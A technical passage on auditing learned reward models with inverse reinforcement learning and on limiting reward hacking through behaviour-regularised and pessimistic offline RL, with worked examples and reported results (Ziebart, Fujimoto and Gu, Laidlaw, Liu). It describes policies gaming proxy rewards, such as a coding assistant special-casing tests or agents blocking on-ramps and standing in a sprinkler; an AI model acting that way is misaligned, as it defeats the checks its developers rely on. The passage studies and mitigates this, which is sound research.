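Classifiers and checklists can show how expert work differs from the trained policy's, but not how much each difference is worth. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can estimate this. An auditor fits a second reward to the demonstrations alone, then looks for behaviour that the second reward and the learned reward rank differently. The fitting never uses the preference labels, so mistakes in them can't affect the second reward. The main difficulty is that very different rewards can explain the same demonstrations equally well.

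### What an optimal expert rules out

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which rewards make a given policy optimal. Let R list the reward of every state. Let P_E hold the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state when the expert chooses the action, and let P_a hold the same probabilities for some alternative action a. The expert's long-run values V satisfy V = R + γP_E V, so V = (I − γP_E)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The expert is optimal exactly when no alternative leads, on average, to states of higher value:

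(P_E − P_a)(I − γP_E)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every alternative action a

This is one linear inequality for each state and each alternative. As an example, suppose someone can patch a bug straight away, or map the component first and then either patch or redesign it. Each of these states pays its reward once, the task then ends, and γ is 0.9. An expert who maps and then redesigns is optimal if

reward(redesign) ≥ reward(patch)

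reward(map) + 0.9 × reward(redesign) ≥ reward(patch)

With mapping at 0 and the redesign at 1, the patch can have any reward up to 0.9. Its true value of 0.6 is allowed, but so are 0.89 and −50. The earlier learned reward, which gives the redesign 0.3 and the patch 0.6, breaks both conditions.

The rewards that satisfy every inequality make up the feasible reward set. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes the same set in terms of the expert's occupancy measure. A reward belongs to the set if we can assign each state a value that is at least the reward for any action there plus the discounted value of the next state, and if the expert's return matches these values. Such values prove that no policy can earn a higher return than the expert's under that reward.

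Constant rewards always belong to the set. If every state gives a reward of c, every state has the value c/(1 − γ), so all actions are equally good and both sides of each inequality are equal. The zero reward is one of these constant rewards, and *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls it degenerate. Fixing the scale doesn't exclude them all. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* requires rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1, which excludes the zero reward but still allows an equal reward for every state-action pair.

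Requiring strict inequalities would exclude constant reward functions, but *Towards Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the inequalities hold strictly only if the expert's policy is the unique optimum. Uniqueness is a bad assumption for writing or programming, where a task usually has many equally good answers.

### Choosing one reward from the set

Ng and Russell suggested selecting a single reward by choosing the one that most clearly separates the expert from other policies. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker, 2025) implements a version that sums the margin between the expert's action and the next best one over all states. It then subtracts λ times the total size of the rewards, which favours rewards that are zero in most states. If λ is too large, the inferred reward is zero in every state.

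They tested it on a simulated 16 × 16 grid, giving the algorithm the optimal action in all 256 cells and the exact probabilities of every move. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one, where 1 is a perfect match and a random reward would score about 0. The optimal policy under the recovered reward chose the right action in 94% of cells. This is a good result, but few auditors will know the expert's choice in every state. Zhu and colleagues also warn that if an expert alternates between conflicting goals, the zero reward can be the only solution. To avoid this, they split the recording wherever the goal changes and fit a reward to each part.

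*A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) suggests a rule that takes less computation. The rule chooses the feasible reward that puts the expert furthest ahead of a deliberately poor policy, such as one that acts at random.

Where the demonstrations don't determine the reward, both rules favor low rewards for the alternatives. In the one-step bug example, with rewards between 0 and 1, the widest margin comes from giving the redesign 1 and everything else 0. The patch, whose true reward is 0.6, then gets the same score as special-casing the tests, whose true reward is 0. The reward model correctly scores the patch at 0.6, but an auditor who took this second reward literally would conclude that the model overvalues it by 0.6.

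### A preference that the best path hides

Castro, Li and Zhang (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts*, show how much an optimal demonstration can conceal. In their simulated room, also a 16 × 16 grid, even-numbered rows are clearly better places to be than odd-numbered rows, but the optimal policy does not reveal this. They ran Abbeel and Ng's feature-matching algorithm on the optimal policy with one feature per cell, which let the algorithm give each cell its own reward, but the reward it found did not distinguish even rows from odd ones.

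When Castro and colleagues added demonstrations from three ranks of worse policies, their own method recovered the preference, and its policies did at least 20% better. The evidence comes from a single grid. Castro wrote the paper in 2011 and posted it unrevised, with a note that he would not submit it in that form.

If an expert chooses the best of three options, and one of the others is slightly worse while the other is terrible, a reward of 1 for the expert's choice and 0 for both alternatives explains the choice perfectly. Yet this reward doesn't distinguish the slightly worse option from the terrible one.

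The error is harmless when the best option is available. But if the best option is a redesign and a release freeze rules it out, training on such a reward doesn't teach a coding assistant to write a patch rather than special-case the tests.

### Maximum entropy

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the assumption that the expert always takes the best path. In their model, better paths are exponentially more likely:

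P(path) = exp(θ · f(path)) / Z(θ)

Here f(path) counts the features along a path, θ holds the weight of each feature, and Z(θ) is the sum of the exponentials over all possible paths, which makes the probabilities sum to 1. This distribution has the highest entropy of all those that match the expert's average feature counts, so it adds no further assumptions about which paths the expert prefers.

Fitting consists of finding the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. The average log-likelihood of a demonstration and its gradient are

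L(θ) = θ · f_E − log Z(θ)

∇L(θ) = f_E − Σ P(path) × f(path)

where f_E is the expert's average feature count. The gradient is the expert's average minus the model's. If experts touch fewer files than the model predicts, the weight on files touched goes down, and fitting stops when the two averages agree. The function has no false peaks when actions have predictable results. When results are partly random, the method needs an approximation, namely that the randomness has little effect on how the expert behaves.

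Constant rewards no longer fit well, because they make all paths equally likely and real experts are more consistent. Suppose an expert redesigns 80% of the time, patches 15% and special-cases 5%, and each kind of fix has its own weight in the reward. The fitted reward puts the redesign ln(0.80/0.15) ≈ 1.67 above the patch, and the patch ln(0.15/0.05) ≈ 1.10 above special-casing. Both gaps can be estimated only because the expert sometimes fails to redesign. For an expert who always redesigns, the likelihood keeps rising as the redesign's lead grows, so no finite lead fits best, and the data again don't determine how patches compare with special-casing.

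The model infers value from frequency, which is risky. If tight deadlines caused the 15% of patches, the fit would still use their frequency as a measure of how good patches are.

The inferred reward also depends on how the model describes choice. If three routes are equally good and two of them share a first turn, Ziebart and colleagues' model gives each route a probability of one third. A model that treats each decision separately gives 25% to each of the two routes that share a turn and 50% to the third. If drivers used all three equally, fitting this second model would assign the two routes that share a turn about 0.69 more reward than the third, even though drivers don't prefer them.

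Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on about 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and 22 features described each route, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. On 7,403 trips held out of training, the predicted route matched 78.8% of the real route's distance on average, compared with 77.7% for the best rival IRL method and 72.4% for a fastest-route rule. The predicted route matched at least 90% of the distance on 53.0% of trips, compared with 50.8% for the rival method and 43.1% for the fastest-route rule.

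The fitted costs predict drivers' behavior slightly better than the alternatives do. Nobody knows what costs drivers really have in mind, so the result can't show that the fitted costs match them.

### Recovering a reward from a classifier

Z(θ) is a sum over every possible path, which is manageable for a road network but not for text. Adversarial IRL avoids the sum by training a policy and a classifier together, as in the adversarial imitation described earlier. The difference is in the form of the classifier, which *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives as

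D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)), with f = g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s)

D is the estimated probability that a step came from the expert, π(a|s) is the policy's probability of taking action a in state s, and s′ is the next state. The function g is meant to be the reward, while h absorbs any potential-based shaping.

In ordinary adversarial imitation, once the policy matches the expert, the best classifier can only guess, so D is 0.5 everywhere and contains no information. Putting the policy's probability into the formula solves this problem, because D = 0.5 then implies exp(f) = π(a|s), so f is the logarithm of the expert's own action probability. For the expert who splits 80/15/5, f is −0.22, −1.90 and −3.00, with the same differences as the maximum-entropy fit. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which introduced adversarial IRL, states that ordinary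 adversarial imitation does not recover a reward at all. It reports that adversarial IRL recovered the true reward up to a constant in small problems where the optimal policy and reward were unambiguous.

That recovery requires g to depend only on the state, and it assumes the true reward does too. This restriction normally keeps shaping out of g, because a shaping term depends on two states. It probably does not help with text written token by token, because each state is the text so far and contains the previous state, so a shaping term can be written as a function of the current state alone. An auditor should therefore compare total rewards for whole answers and give little weight to the reward of any single token.

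### Learning the whole set

An auditor could try to learn the whole set of feasible rewards instead of choosing one, and rely only on conclusions that hold for every reward in the set. Lazzati and colleagues prove that learning the set can require observing the expert in every state, even when the reward has a very simple form.

Their proof uses single-step problems. Suppose there are 1,000 prompts, each with the same two possible answers, A and B. Every candidate reward gives B zero and gives A the same number θ, between −1 and 1, on every prompt. If the expert always chooses A, any θ from 0 to 1 is feasible. If the expert chooses B on just one prompt, that prompt requires θ ≤ 0 and the others require θ ≥ 0, so only θ = 0 is feasible. An algorithm that skips even one prompt cannot distinguish these two cases. Any algorithm that always finds the right set therefore needs at least 1,000 observations,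 and the same argument works for any number of prompts. They prove a similar result for experts who are suboptimal by a known amount.

The difficulty comes from requiring the expert to be exactly optimal. With θ = 1, the expert who picks B once loses one point on one prompt in a thousand, so the non-compatibility is only 0.001. That single choice changes the set completely but barely changes the graded measure, which is a good reason to prefer the graded measure for audits.

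### What a fixed dataset can still certify

Auditors often can't ask the expert for more demonstrations or experiment in the environment. In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) study inverse reinforcement learning from two fixed datasets, one from the expert and one from a policy that may explore more widely. They require the expert to be optimal only from the starting states, so the data need not show what the expert would do in states the expert never reaches.

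The remaining problem is that nobody knows where actions missing from both datasets lead. Lazzati and colleagues consider every possibility that fits the data. A candidate reward is certainly feasible if it makes the expert optimal under all of these possibilities, and certainly infeasible if it does so under none. If it does so under only some, the data are not enough to tell whether the reward is feasible.

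For example, suppose a candidate reward gives an untried command 0.2 immediately, and the best return available afterwards is between 0 and 0.5, depending on where the command leads. The command is therefore worth between 0.2 and 0.7. If the expert's actions earn 0.8 under this reward, the expert is optimal with respect to this command. If they earn 0.1, the expert is certainly not optimal, and if they earn 0.6, we can't tell from the data. Their algorithm PIRLO also allows for sampling error by certifying or rejecting a reward only when the conclusion holds for all transition probabilities that are plausible given the data. They suggest using it to check the output of other IRL methods, and ran it on highway driving data as an illustration.

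Few rewards can be certified from recordings of the expert alone. Lazzati and colleagues prove that any such reward must score the expert's action at least as high as every other action in the same state, at every step. Suppose mapping a component is worth 0, patching it 0.6 and redesigning it 1, and an expert who maps and then redesigns is optimal under these rewards. If the recordings contain no patches, it remains possible that patching leaves the component in the same state as mapping does. Patching and then redesigning would then earn 1.6, more than the expert's 1. The true reward can't be certified, because the expert accepts a low reward now for a higher one later.

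Such rewards can be certified with enough data on where the other actions lead. The trained policy's own logs are an obvious source of that data. An assistant that constantly patches will have logged the results of many patches, so its logs are useful here even though they give no direct evidence about the value of a redesign.

### Comparing the two rewards

Subtracting the second reward from the learned reward step by step would be misleading, because equivalent rewards can still differ by a constant, in scale or by potential-based shaping. The distance in *Offline Inverse RL* does not correct for any of these differences. It divides the difference between two rewards by the largest absolute value in either, which only limits how large the distance can get.

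Three measures designed for this purpose are EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison), DARD (dynamics-aware reward distance) and STARC (standardised reward comparison). They all begin by converting each reward to a standard form that is the same for every shaped version of it. EPIC does so with

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where S, S′ and A are random states and actions drawn independently from fixed distributions, with the same one for S and S′. If R contains a shaping term, the four parts of the formula cancel it exactly. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards and reports √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exact opposites.

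EPIC draws states independently, so it scores transitions that could never happen, such as a jump from an empty file to a finished program. A learned reward may give these transitions arbitrary values. DARD uses a model of the environment to stay closer to transitions that can occur. STARC is a family of measures that standardise and rescale rewards so that the distance between them is tied to regret. A small distance guarantees that a policy trained on one reward can't do very badly under the other.

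For single answers to a prompt, the standard form is the score minus the average score for that prompt, so the result depends mainly on which answers the auditor includes. In the original bug example, suppose the inferred reward equals the true one.

| Answers used in the comparison | Correlation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Patch, redesign and special-casing equally | −0.56 | 0.88 |
| Starting mix (49% patch, 49% special-casing, 2% redesign) | 0.59 | 0.45 |
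| Patch and special-casing only | 1.00 | 0 |

Without redesigns, the two rewards look identical, even though one of them leads to a regret of 0.4. A distance computed on the trained policy's own output can therefore miss undervaluation, just as an audit by human judges can. The sample has to include many more expert answers than the policy would produce.

### Interpreting a disagreement

Suppose the inferred reward scores the redesign above the patch, and the learned reward does the opposite. The learned reward may undervalue redesigns, but the expert may also have over-engineered the fix or followed a company rule unrelated to quality. The inferred reward would look the same in all three cases. The distance between the two rewards is symmetric, so it can't be used to tell which one is wrong, and someone has to examine the actual fixes.

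Some disagreements aren't worth that effort. If the two rewards differ only in how they score patches and special-casing, and the expert did neither, the inferred scores for them came from the fitting rule, not from evidence. An auditor can filter out many of these disagreements by fitting several rewards under different assumptions and keeping only those that appear every time.

For single answers to prompts with demonstrations, the cases that pass this filter are mostly the ones the ranking test finds, where the reward model scores another answer above the expert's. The main advantage of a fitted reward is that it can also score answers to prompts without demonstrations. Those scores depend on how well the fitted pattern generalises, so they are better for choosing where to collect the next demonstrations than for concluding that the reward model is wrong.

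### One correct answer among many

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* and *Beyond Imitation*, described earlier, show that a fitted reward can help train language models, but they don't show that it would catch an error in a separate reward model.

Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, address the more basic question of what a demonstrated answer implies about other possible answers. A mathematics problem can have millions of correct written solutions, so an expert who supplies one has shown that it is correct but not that other answers are wrong.

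Joshi and colleagues compare two assumptions that make learning possible. One is that the demonstrator is simple, meaning that the expert's way of choosing answers belongs to a small known class. The other is that the reward is simple, meaning that the rule for what counts as correct belongs to a small known class, while the expert may choose among correct answers in any way. If each of 1,000 prompts has three correct answers, a single reward is compatible with 3¹⁰⁰⁰ different experts, each of whom always answers a given prompt the same way. They show that, for an optimal expert, assuming a simple reward is strictly weaker and therefore safer.

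Ordinary fine-tuning maximises the likelihood of the demonstrated answers. This works well if the demonstrator is simple, but Joshi and colleagues prove that it can fail if the reward is simple and the demonstrator is not. In one of their examples, the possible answers are 0 and 1, and there are two candidate rewards, one that accepts only 0 and one that accepts both. If the first reward is the true one, every demonstration is 0. The second reward also fits these demonstrations perfectly, so a maximum-likelihood policy may answer 1 on every new prompt.

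Assuming that the expert picks evenly among all correct answers does not solve the problem. Suppose there are 20 possible answers and the expert always gives the same one. The true reward accepts that answer and ten others, while a false reward accepts it and the remaining nine. Each demonstration is slightly more likely under the false reward (1/10 rather than 1/11), so maximum likelihood selects the false reward however many times the expert repeats the answer. A policy that picks evenly among the answers this reward accepts is right only 10% of the time.

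Their own method keeps a weight for every candidate reward. For each prompt it works as follows:

1. Give the answer that has the most total weight behind it.
2. See the expert's answer, without being told whether its own was right.
3. Discard every candidate that rejects the expert's answer.
4. Double the weight of every remaining candidate that rejects the learner's answer.

The learner chose the answer with the most support, so the weight lost in the third step is at least as large as the weight gained in the fourth, and the total weight never rises. Each real mistake doubles the weight of the true reward, which can never exceed the total. With 1,000 candidates, the learner can make at most nine mistakes, since a tenth would raise the true reward's weight to 1,024. A plain majority vote among the candidates that fit the data can make a number of mistakes proportional to the number of candidates.

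In the general version, scores can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and the expert can be imperfect. A candidate's weight is multiplied by

(1 + η)^(best score − score of learner's answer) × (1 − η)^(best score − score of expert's answer)

where η sets the size of the updates. The second exponent is the candidate's non-compatibility on that one prompt. In the bug example with η = 0.5, if the learner proposes a patch, the flawed reward model's weight falls to 0.5^0.3 ≈ 0.81 of its previous value, while the true reward's weight rises to 1.5^0.4 ≈ 1.18. After ten such prompts the flawed reward model has about an eighth of its original weight.

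An auditor can apply the same principle without running the algorithm. The auditor should trust a reward model less if it scores an expert's answer well below the answer it scores highest, but not merely because it scores an undemonstrated answer as highly as the expert's. Methods that treat every answer except the demonstration as a negative example violate this principle and can teach a reward model to undervalue equally good answers.

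The guarantee has limited practical use for large reward models. Joshi and colleagues note that for a reward model with N parameters of 32 bits each, the logarithm of the number of candidates is at most 32N. For a model with a billion parameters, the bound on mistakes is therefore 32 billion. The method also needs a separate weight for every candidate, and nobody could store that many. It is designed to answer about as well as the demonstrator, not to identify the true reward. Several candidates may still have large weights at the end, and the doubling step raises the weights of strict candidates even when the answer they reject was correct.

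### Work better than the demonstrations

Suppose someone could have fixed the bug by making the whole component unnecessary, but no expert thought of it. Suppose also that this fix is truly worth 1.3, more than the redesign. If the auditor assumes the experts are optimal, every feasible reward must score this fix no higher than the redesign, so the inferred reward undervalues it. A reward model that correctly gave the fix 1.3 would then appear to be wrong.

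The maximum-entropy model doesn't require the expert to be perfect, but it has the same problem if each kind of fix has its own weight. A fix that never appears in the demonstrations gets the lowest reward. IRL can therefore show where a reward model undervalues what experts did, but on its own it is a poor guide to what an ideal policy would do that the experts didn't.

Features can help because they let a reward extend to behaviour that nobody demonstrated. Ziebart and colleagues' weights per mile and per turn can be used to score every route in Pittsburgh, including ones that no taxi took. If experts consistently leave fewer lines of code to maintain, a reward fitted to that feature could score the removal above every redesign in the data. It would also score deleting necessary code highly, unless another feature measured the damage.

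## Behaviour-regularised reinforcement learning

Developers can also leave a flawed reward unchanged and limit how far a policy follows it. *Behaviour-regularised* reinforcement learning trains a policy to score highly but penalises it for departing from the behaviour in a dataset, or from a trusted *base policy*. If the dataset contains only expert work, the penalty can keep the policy close to good behaviour that the learned reward undervalues.

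In the bug example, suppose the dataset contains only redesigns and any other fix receives a fixed penalty. A patch scores 0.3 more than a redesign, so a penalty above 0.3 makes the policy redesign, although nobody has corrected the reward. If the dataset contains only patches, the penalty favours patches instead. Even if someone then corrected the redesign's score to 1.0, which is 0.4 more than the patch's, a penalty above 0.4 would still stop the policy from redesigning.

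### The general objective

Most of these methods come from offline reinforcement learning, and many use an actor and a critic. The critic is a model that estimates the values of actions, and the actor is the policy, which learns to take actions with high estimates. The critic estimates an action's value by adding the action's reward to the discounted value of the actor's next action. If the data don't contain that next action, the critic has to extrapolate. The actor tends to choose actions that the critic has overestimated, and the error then spreads back to the estimates for earlier steps. An offline learner cannot discover the mistake by trying the action.

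Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, put many of the proposed remedies into one framework, called BRAC (behavior regularized actor critic). The policy maximises

Σₜ γᵗ × E[R(s, a) − α × D(π, π_b)]

where π is the policy's distribution over actions in state s and π_b is the distribution in the data, which usually has to be estimated by cloning. D is a measure of how much the two differ, such as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With α = 0 this is ordinary reinforcement learning, and as α grows it approaches imitation.

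The penalty for departing from the data can be added to the critic's value estimates or to the actor's objective. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls these critic penalisation and actor penalisation. Critic penalisation lowers the value of an action that leads to states where the policy will later depart from the data, whereas penalising only the actor accounts for just the present departure.

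Wu and colleagues tested variants on four simulated robots, using datasets of a million steps from half-trained policies with added noise. They found that many complications in earlier methods were unnecessary. A fixed α did slightly better than one that adjusted itself to keep the policy within a set distance of the data, because the policy almost never stayed within that distance and the adjustment kept raising α. *BRAC+* (2021) proves that, under mild assumptions, the critic's values can diverge even when the policy is kept near the data, and adds a further penalty to the critic's training to prevent this.

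### TD3+BC

Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the idea to a small change to TD3, a standard actor-critic algorithm. Their version, TD3+BC, adds a behavioural cloning term, so the policy maximises the average over the dataset of

λ × Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

Here Q is the critic's estimate, π(s) is the policy's action and a is the action in the data. The size of Q depends on the scale of the rewards, so the method sets λ to 2.5 divided by the average absolute value of Q. Multiplying every reward by ten then leaves λQ unchanged. The method also rescales each feature of the state to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

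For a single number such as a steering angle, the best action is the action in the data plus λ/2 times the slope of Q. If Q averages 100 and rises by 10 per unit of steering, λ is 0.025 and the policy moves 0.125 away from the data, on a scale from −1 to 1. The policy therefore takes a limited step in the direction the critic scores higher, which is the wrong direction if the critic undervalues the better one.

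Fujimoto and Gu tested the method on three simulated robots, using five kinds of data. The table shows their results averaged over the robots, on a scale where an expert scores about 100.

| Source of the data | Behavioural cloning | TD3+BC |
|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 4 | 8 |
| Half-trained policy | 26 | 74 |
| Earlier training runs of the half-trained policy | 21 | 33 |
| Half-trained policy and expert | 56 | 104 |
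| Expert | 91 | 108 |

The largest gain over cloning came with data from a half-trained policy, which left a lot to improve. With expert data, performance hardly changed on two of the three robots, and the third accounts for nearly all of the difference. These experiments used the true reward, so the critic's only errors came from estimation. They don't show how well the method would work with a reward that is wrong about expert behaviour.

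A penalty does not guarantee that a policy keeps an expert's skill either. In the same comparison, an earlier implementation of BRAC scored between −0.2 and 6.6 on expert data. TD3+BC never did worse than cloning, but its performance varied a lot between episodes, as did that of the other offline methods. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents TD3+BC as a simple and strong baseline.

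### Pessimism

Pessimistic methods lower the value estimates themselves wherever data are thin, which guards against the lucky trials in Jin and colleagues' example. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, prove that such luck can matter even when more than 90% of the data come from the best action. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, picking the action with the highest average reward in the data can earn almost 0.3 less in expectation than picking the best action.

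Their remedy is to rank actions by a lower confidence bound:

average reward − √(ln(2A/δ) / (2n))

A is the number of actions, n is the number of times the data contain the action being scored, and δ is the accepted probability of error. With three kinds of fix and δ = 0.05, the deduction is about 1.55/√n. If the data contain 980 patches averaging 0.6 and five redesigns averaging 1.0, patches score 0.55 and redesigns score 0.31, so the learner patches. It would choose redesigns only if the data contained at least twelve, all worth 1.0. A fix that nobody has tried scores −1.

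This undervaluation is deliberate. The justification is that a learner will choose an action it overestimates and get a worse result than predicted, whereas underestimating an action only means missing an improvement. Accepting missed improvements is often reasonable for a system that has to work on its first deployment, but the deduction makes low scores ambiguous. An auditor who scores demonstrations with a pessimistic reward should also score them without the deduction. A redesign that scores 0.31 with the deduction and 1.0 without it needs more data, while one that scores low both times may point to an error in the reward model.

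### The coverage coefficient

How much pessimism costs depends on how well the data cover the ideal policy. Rashidinejad and colleagues measure this by the *single-policy coverage coefficient*, the largest ratio between the ideal policy's occupancy measure and the data's:

C* = max over (s, a) of d_ideal(s, a) / d_data(s, a)

If the ideal policy produced the data, C* is 1. If the ideal policy always redesigns, C* is 50 when redesigns make up 2% of the data and infinite when the data contain none.

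For a single decision, the regret of the pessimistic rule is at most

2 × √(C* × ln(2A/δ) / N)

with probability at least 1 − 2δ, where N is the total number of trials. The reason is that only about N/C* of the trials involve the ideal action, and the error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of trials behind it. For three kinds of fix and δ = 0.05, keeping regret below 0.1 takes about 3,800 trials when C* is 2 and about 96,000 when it is 50. They also prove that when C* is at least 2, no method can improve on this in general by more than constant and logarithmic factors. When C* is infinite, the data look the same whether redesigns are excellent or terrible, so no guarantee against the ideal policy is possible.

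Without pessimism, the data have to cover every policy that the learner might choose, because any poorly covered action could have a high average by chance. With pessimism, they need to cover only the policy that the learner is compared with. That policy doesn't have to be ideal, so a pessimistic learner does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. If the data cover patches but not redesigns, the learner can match the best patching policy and still fall far short of the ideal.

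Better coverage reduces noise but doesn't correct a reward model's systematic errors. If the model scores every redesign at 0.3, the average will still be 0.3 after a million redesigns.

### What changes with expert data

If the ideal action makes up more than half of the data, so that C* is below 2, a learner can ignore the rewards and copy the most common action. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that the expected regret is then at most exp(−N × K), where N is the number of demonstrations and K is the KL divergence between a fair coin and one that lands heads with probability 1/C*. For an expert who redesigns 80% of the time, C* is 1.25 and K is about 0.22, so twenty demonstrations reduce the bound to about 0.012. Errors in the reward model cannot affect this result, because the rule never uses the reward.

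The same rule fails completely if the ideal action is in the minority. If an expert usually patches and occasionally redesigns, the rule would select patching. Pessimism would too if the deduction is large enough, because the most common action has the smallest deduction and is then chosen whatever the rewards are.

With S different prompts, the pessimistic rule's expected regret is at most about √(S(C* − 1)/N) + S/N, ignoring constants and logarithms. The second term comes from prompts whose ideal answer never appears in the data. For 1,000 prompts and 100,000 samples, the formula gives 0.71 when C* is 50, 0.06 when it is 1.25 and 0.01 when it is 1. These values mean little on their own without the constants, but comparing them shows how much nearly ideal data help. The rule also doesn't require advance knowledge of how good the data are.

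### Rewards that correlate with the true one

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw and colleagues consider a reward that is wrong rather than merely noisy. They observe that people usually choose a reward because it works on familiar behaviour. They therefore call a learned reward an *r-correlated proxy* if its correlation with the true reward is r, with r above 0, over the states and actions that a base policy visits. Elsewhere the two rewards may differ by any amount. A proxy is hackable if fully optimising it leads to a lower true return than the base policy's.

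The flawed reward in the bug example is not hackable by this definition, because patches are worth 0.6 and the starting mix averages 0.31. It is hackable under the stricter definition of Skalse and colleagues.

Their main theorem gives a lower bound on how much a new policy improves on the base:

(T(new) − T(base)) / σ_T ≥ (1/r) × [(L(new) − L(base)) / σ_L − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

T and L are the true and learned returns, and σ_T and σ_L are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. The last term contains the *chi-squared divergence* between the two occupancy measures:

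χ² = Σ d_new(s, a)² / d_base(s, a) − 1

To derive the bound, we rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. The part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain then has variance 1 − r². Moving from the base policy to another can raise the average of that part by at most √((1 − r²) × χ²). Any gain in the proxy beyond this amount must come from the true reward.

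Suppose r is 0.9 and the new policy raises the proxy return by 2 standard deviations. With a divergence of 4, the penalty is 0.87, so the bound guarantees a true gain of (2 − 0.87)/0.9, or about 1.25 standard deviations. With a divergence of 25, the penalty is 2.18, which exceeds the proxy gain, so the bound no longer guarantees any improvement. It guarantees one only when the divergence is below about 21.

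Shifting to rare behaviour quickly exceeds such limits. If the new policy always does something that the base policy does 1% of the time, the divergence is 1/0.01 − 1 = 99, and the proxy would have to rise by more than 4.3 standard deviations before the bound guaranteed any gain. If the base policy never does it, the divergence is infinite. The theorem therefore requires the new policy to stay within the base policy's *support*, the states and actions that the base policy sometimes visits. The theorem cannot guarantee an improvement that exists only outside the support, even one that raises both rewards.

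### Why the penalty should cover states

Language model training usually penalises differences between the two policies' action probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that this penalty gives no such guarantee in tasks with many steps, because small changes in action can add up to a large change in the states the policy reaches.

Their proof uses a good state and a bad state, and the proxy ranks the bad one higher. At each step, the base policy has a small chance of leaving the good state for the bad one, from which it never returns. The new policy doubles that chance. With a discount factor of 0.99, the chance rises from 1% to 2%, which barely changes the action probabilities, yet the new policy spends a third less time in the good state.

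Penalising actions is equivalent to penalising occupancy when a language model writes one answer and receives one score, but the two differ for an agent whose tool calls or conversations have unpredictable results. Occupancy measures are hard to compute directly, so their algorithm, ORPO (occupancy-regularized policy optimization), estimates the ratio between them using the kind of classifier described earlier.

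They tested it in five environments:

- In traffic control, the proxy rewards average speed, and the true reward is based on commuting time. An unrestrained policy blocks the on-ramps so that motorway traffic flows freely.
- In pandemic control, the proxy omits the political cost of restrictions.
- In glucose control for diabetes, the proxy favours saving money on insulin, and the true reward measures the patient's health.
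- In the language model task, a small reward model is the proxy and a larger one stands in for the true reward.
- In a grid world, a robot waters tomatoes but also earns proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered.

The table gives the median true return over five training runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. Traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

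| Method | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No regularisation | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Actions, KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Actions, chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| State-action occupancy, KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
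| State-action occupancy, chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| Training on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Without regularisation, every policy ended up far worse than its base. In glucose control, penalising action differences prevented this large drop but still left the policy slightly worse than the base, while penalising occupancy differences improved it greatly. Switching from KL to chi-squared made much less difference there (−48.9 for KL, −47.6 for chi-squared), and in the language model task the advantage of chi-squared was smaller than the spread between KL runs. The choice between actions and occupancy seems to matter more than the choice of divergence, except in the tomato world.

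The results look somewhat better than they should, because the researchers used the true reward to choose each penalty strength. Developers would have less need for a proxy if they could measure the true reward that freely.

### Preparing for the worst correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, avoid that choice by training for the worst case. Their *max-min* method considers every reward that has correlation r with the proxy under the base policy, finds the one under which the current policy does worst, and trains the policy to do better under it. With both rewards rescaled as before and p as the policy's proxy gain, its worst-case gain over the base is

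r × p − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − p²)

For r = 0.9, p = 2 and a divergence of 4, the new formula gives 1.8, up from 1.25 with the earlier one. Both formulas reach zero at the same divergence, about 21 in this example, so the new one certifies larger gains but no additional policies.

The correlation places no limit on the true reward outside the base policy's support, so the worst case there is arbitrarily bad. The true reward could just as well be excellent, but a method that plans for the worst case treats a useful redesign the same as a disaster if the base policy would never produce either.

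The next table compares the two methods. The true returns are in original units, with glucose in thousands. Liu and colleagues report somewhat different returns for the base policies, so these figures are not comparable with those in the previous table. The worst-case gains are in standard deviations and leave out runs that went outside the base policy's support.

| Environment | Base, true | ORPO, true | Max-min, true | ORPO, worst case | Max-min, worst case |
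|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |
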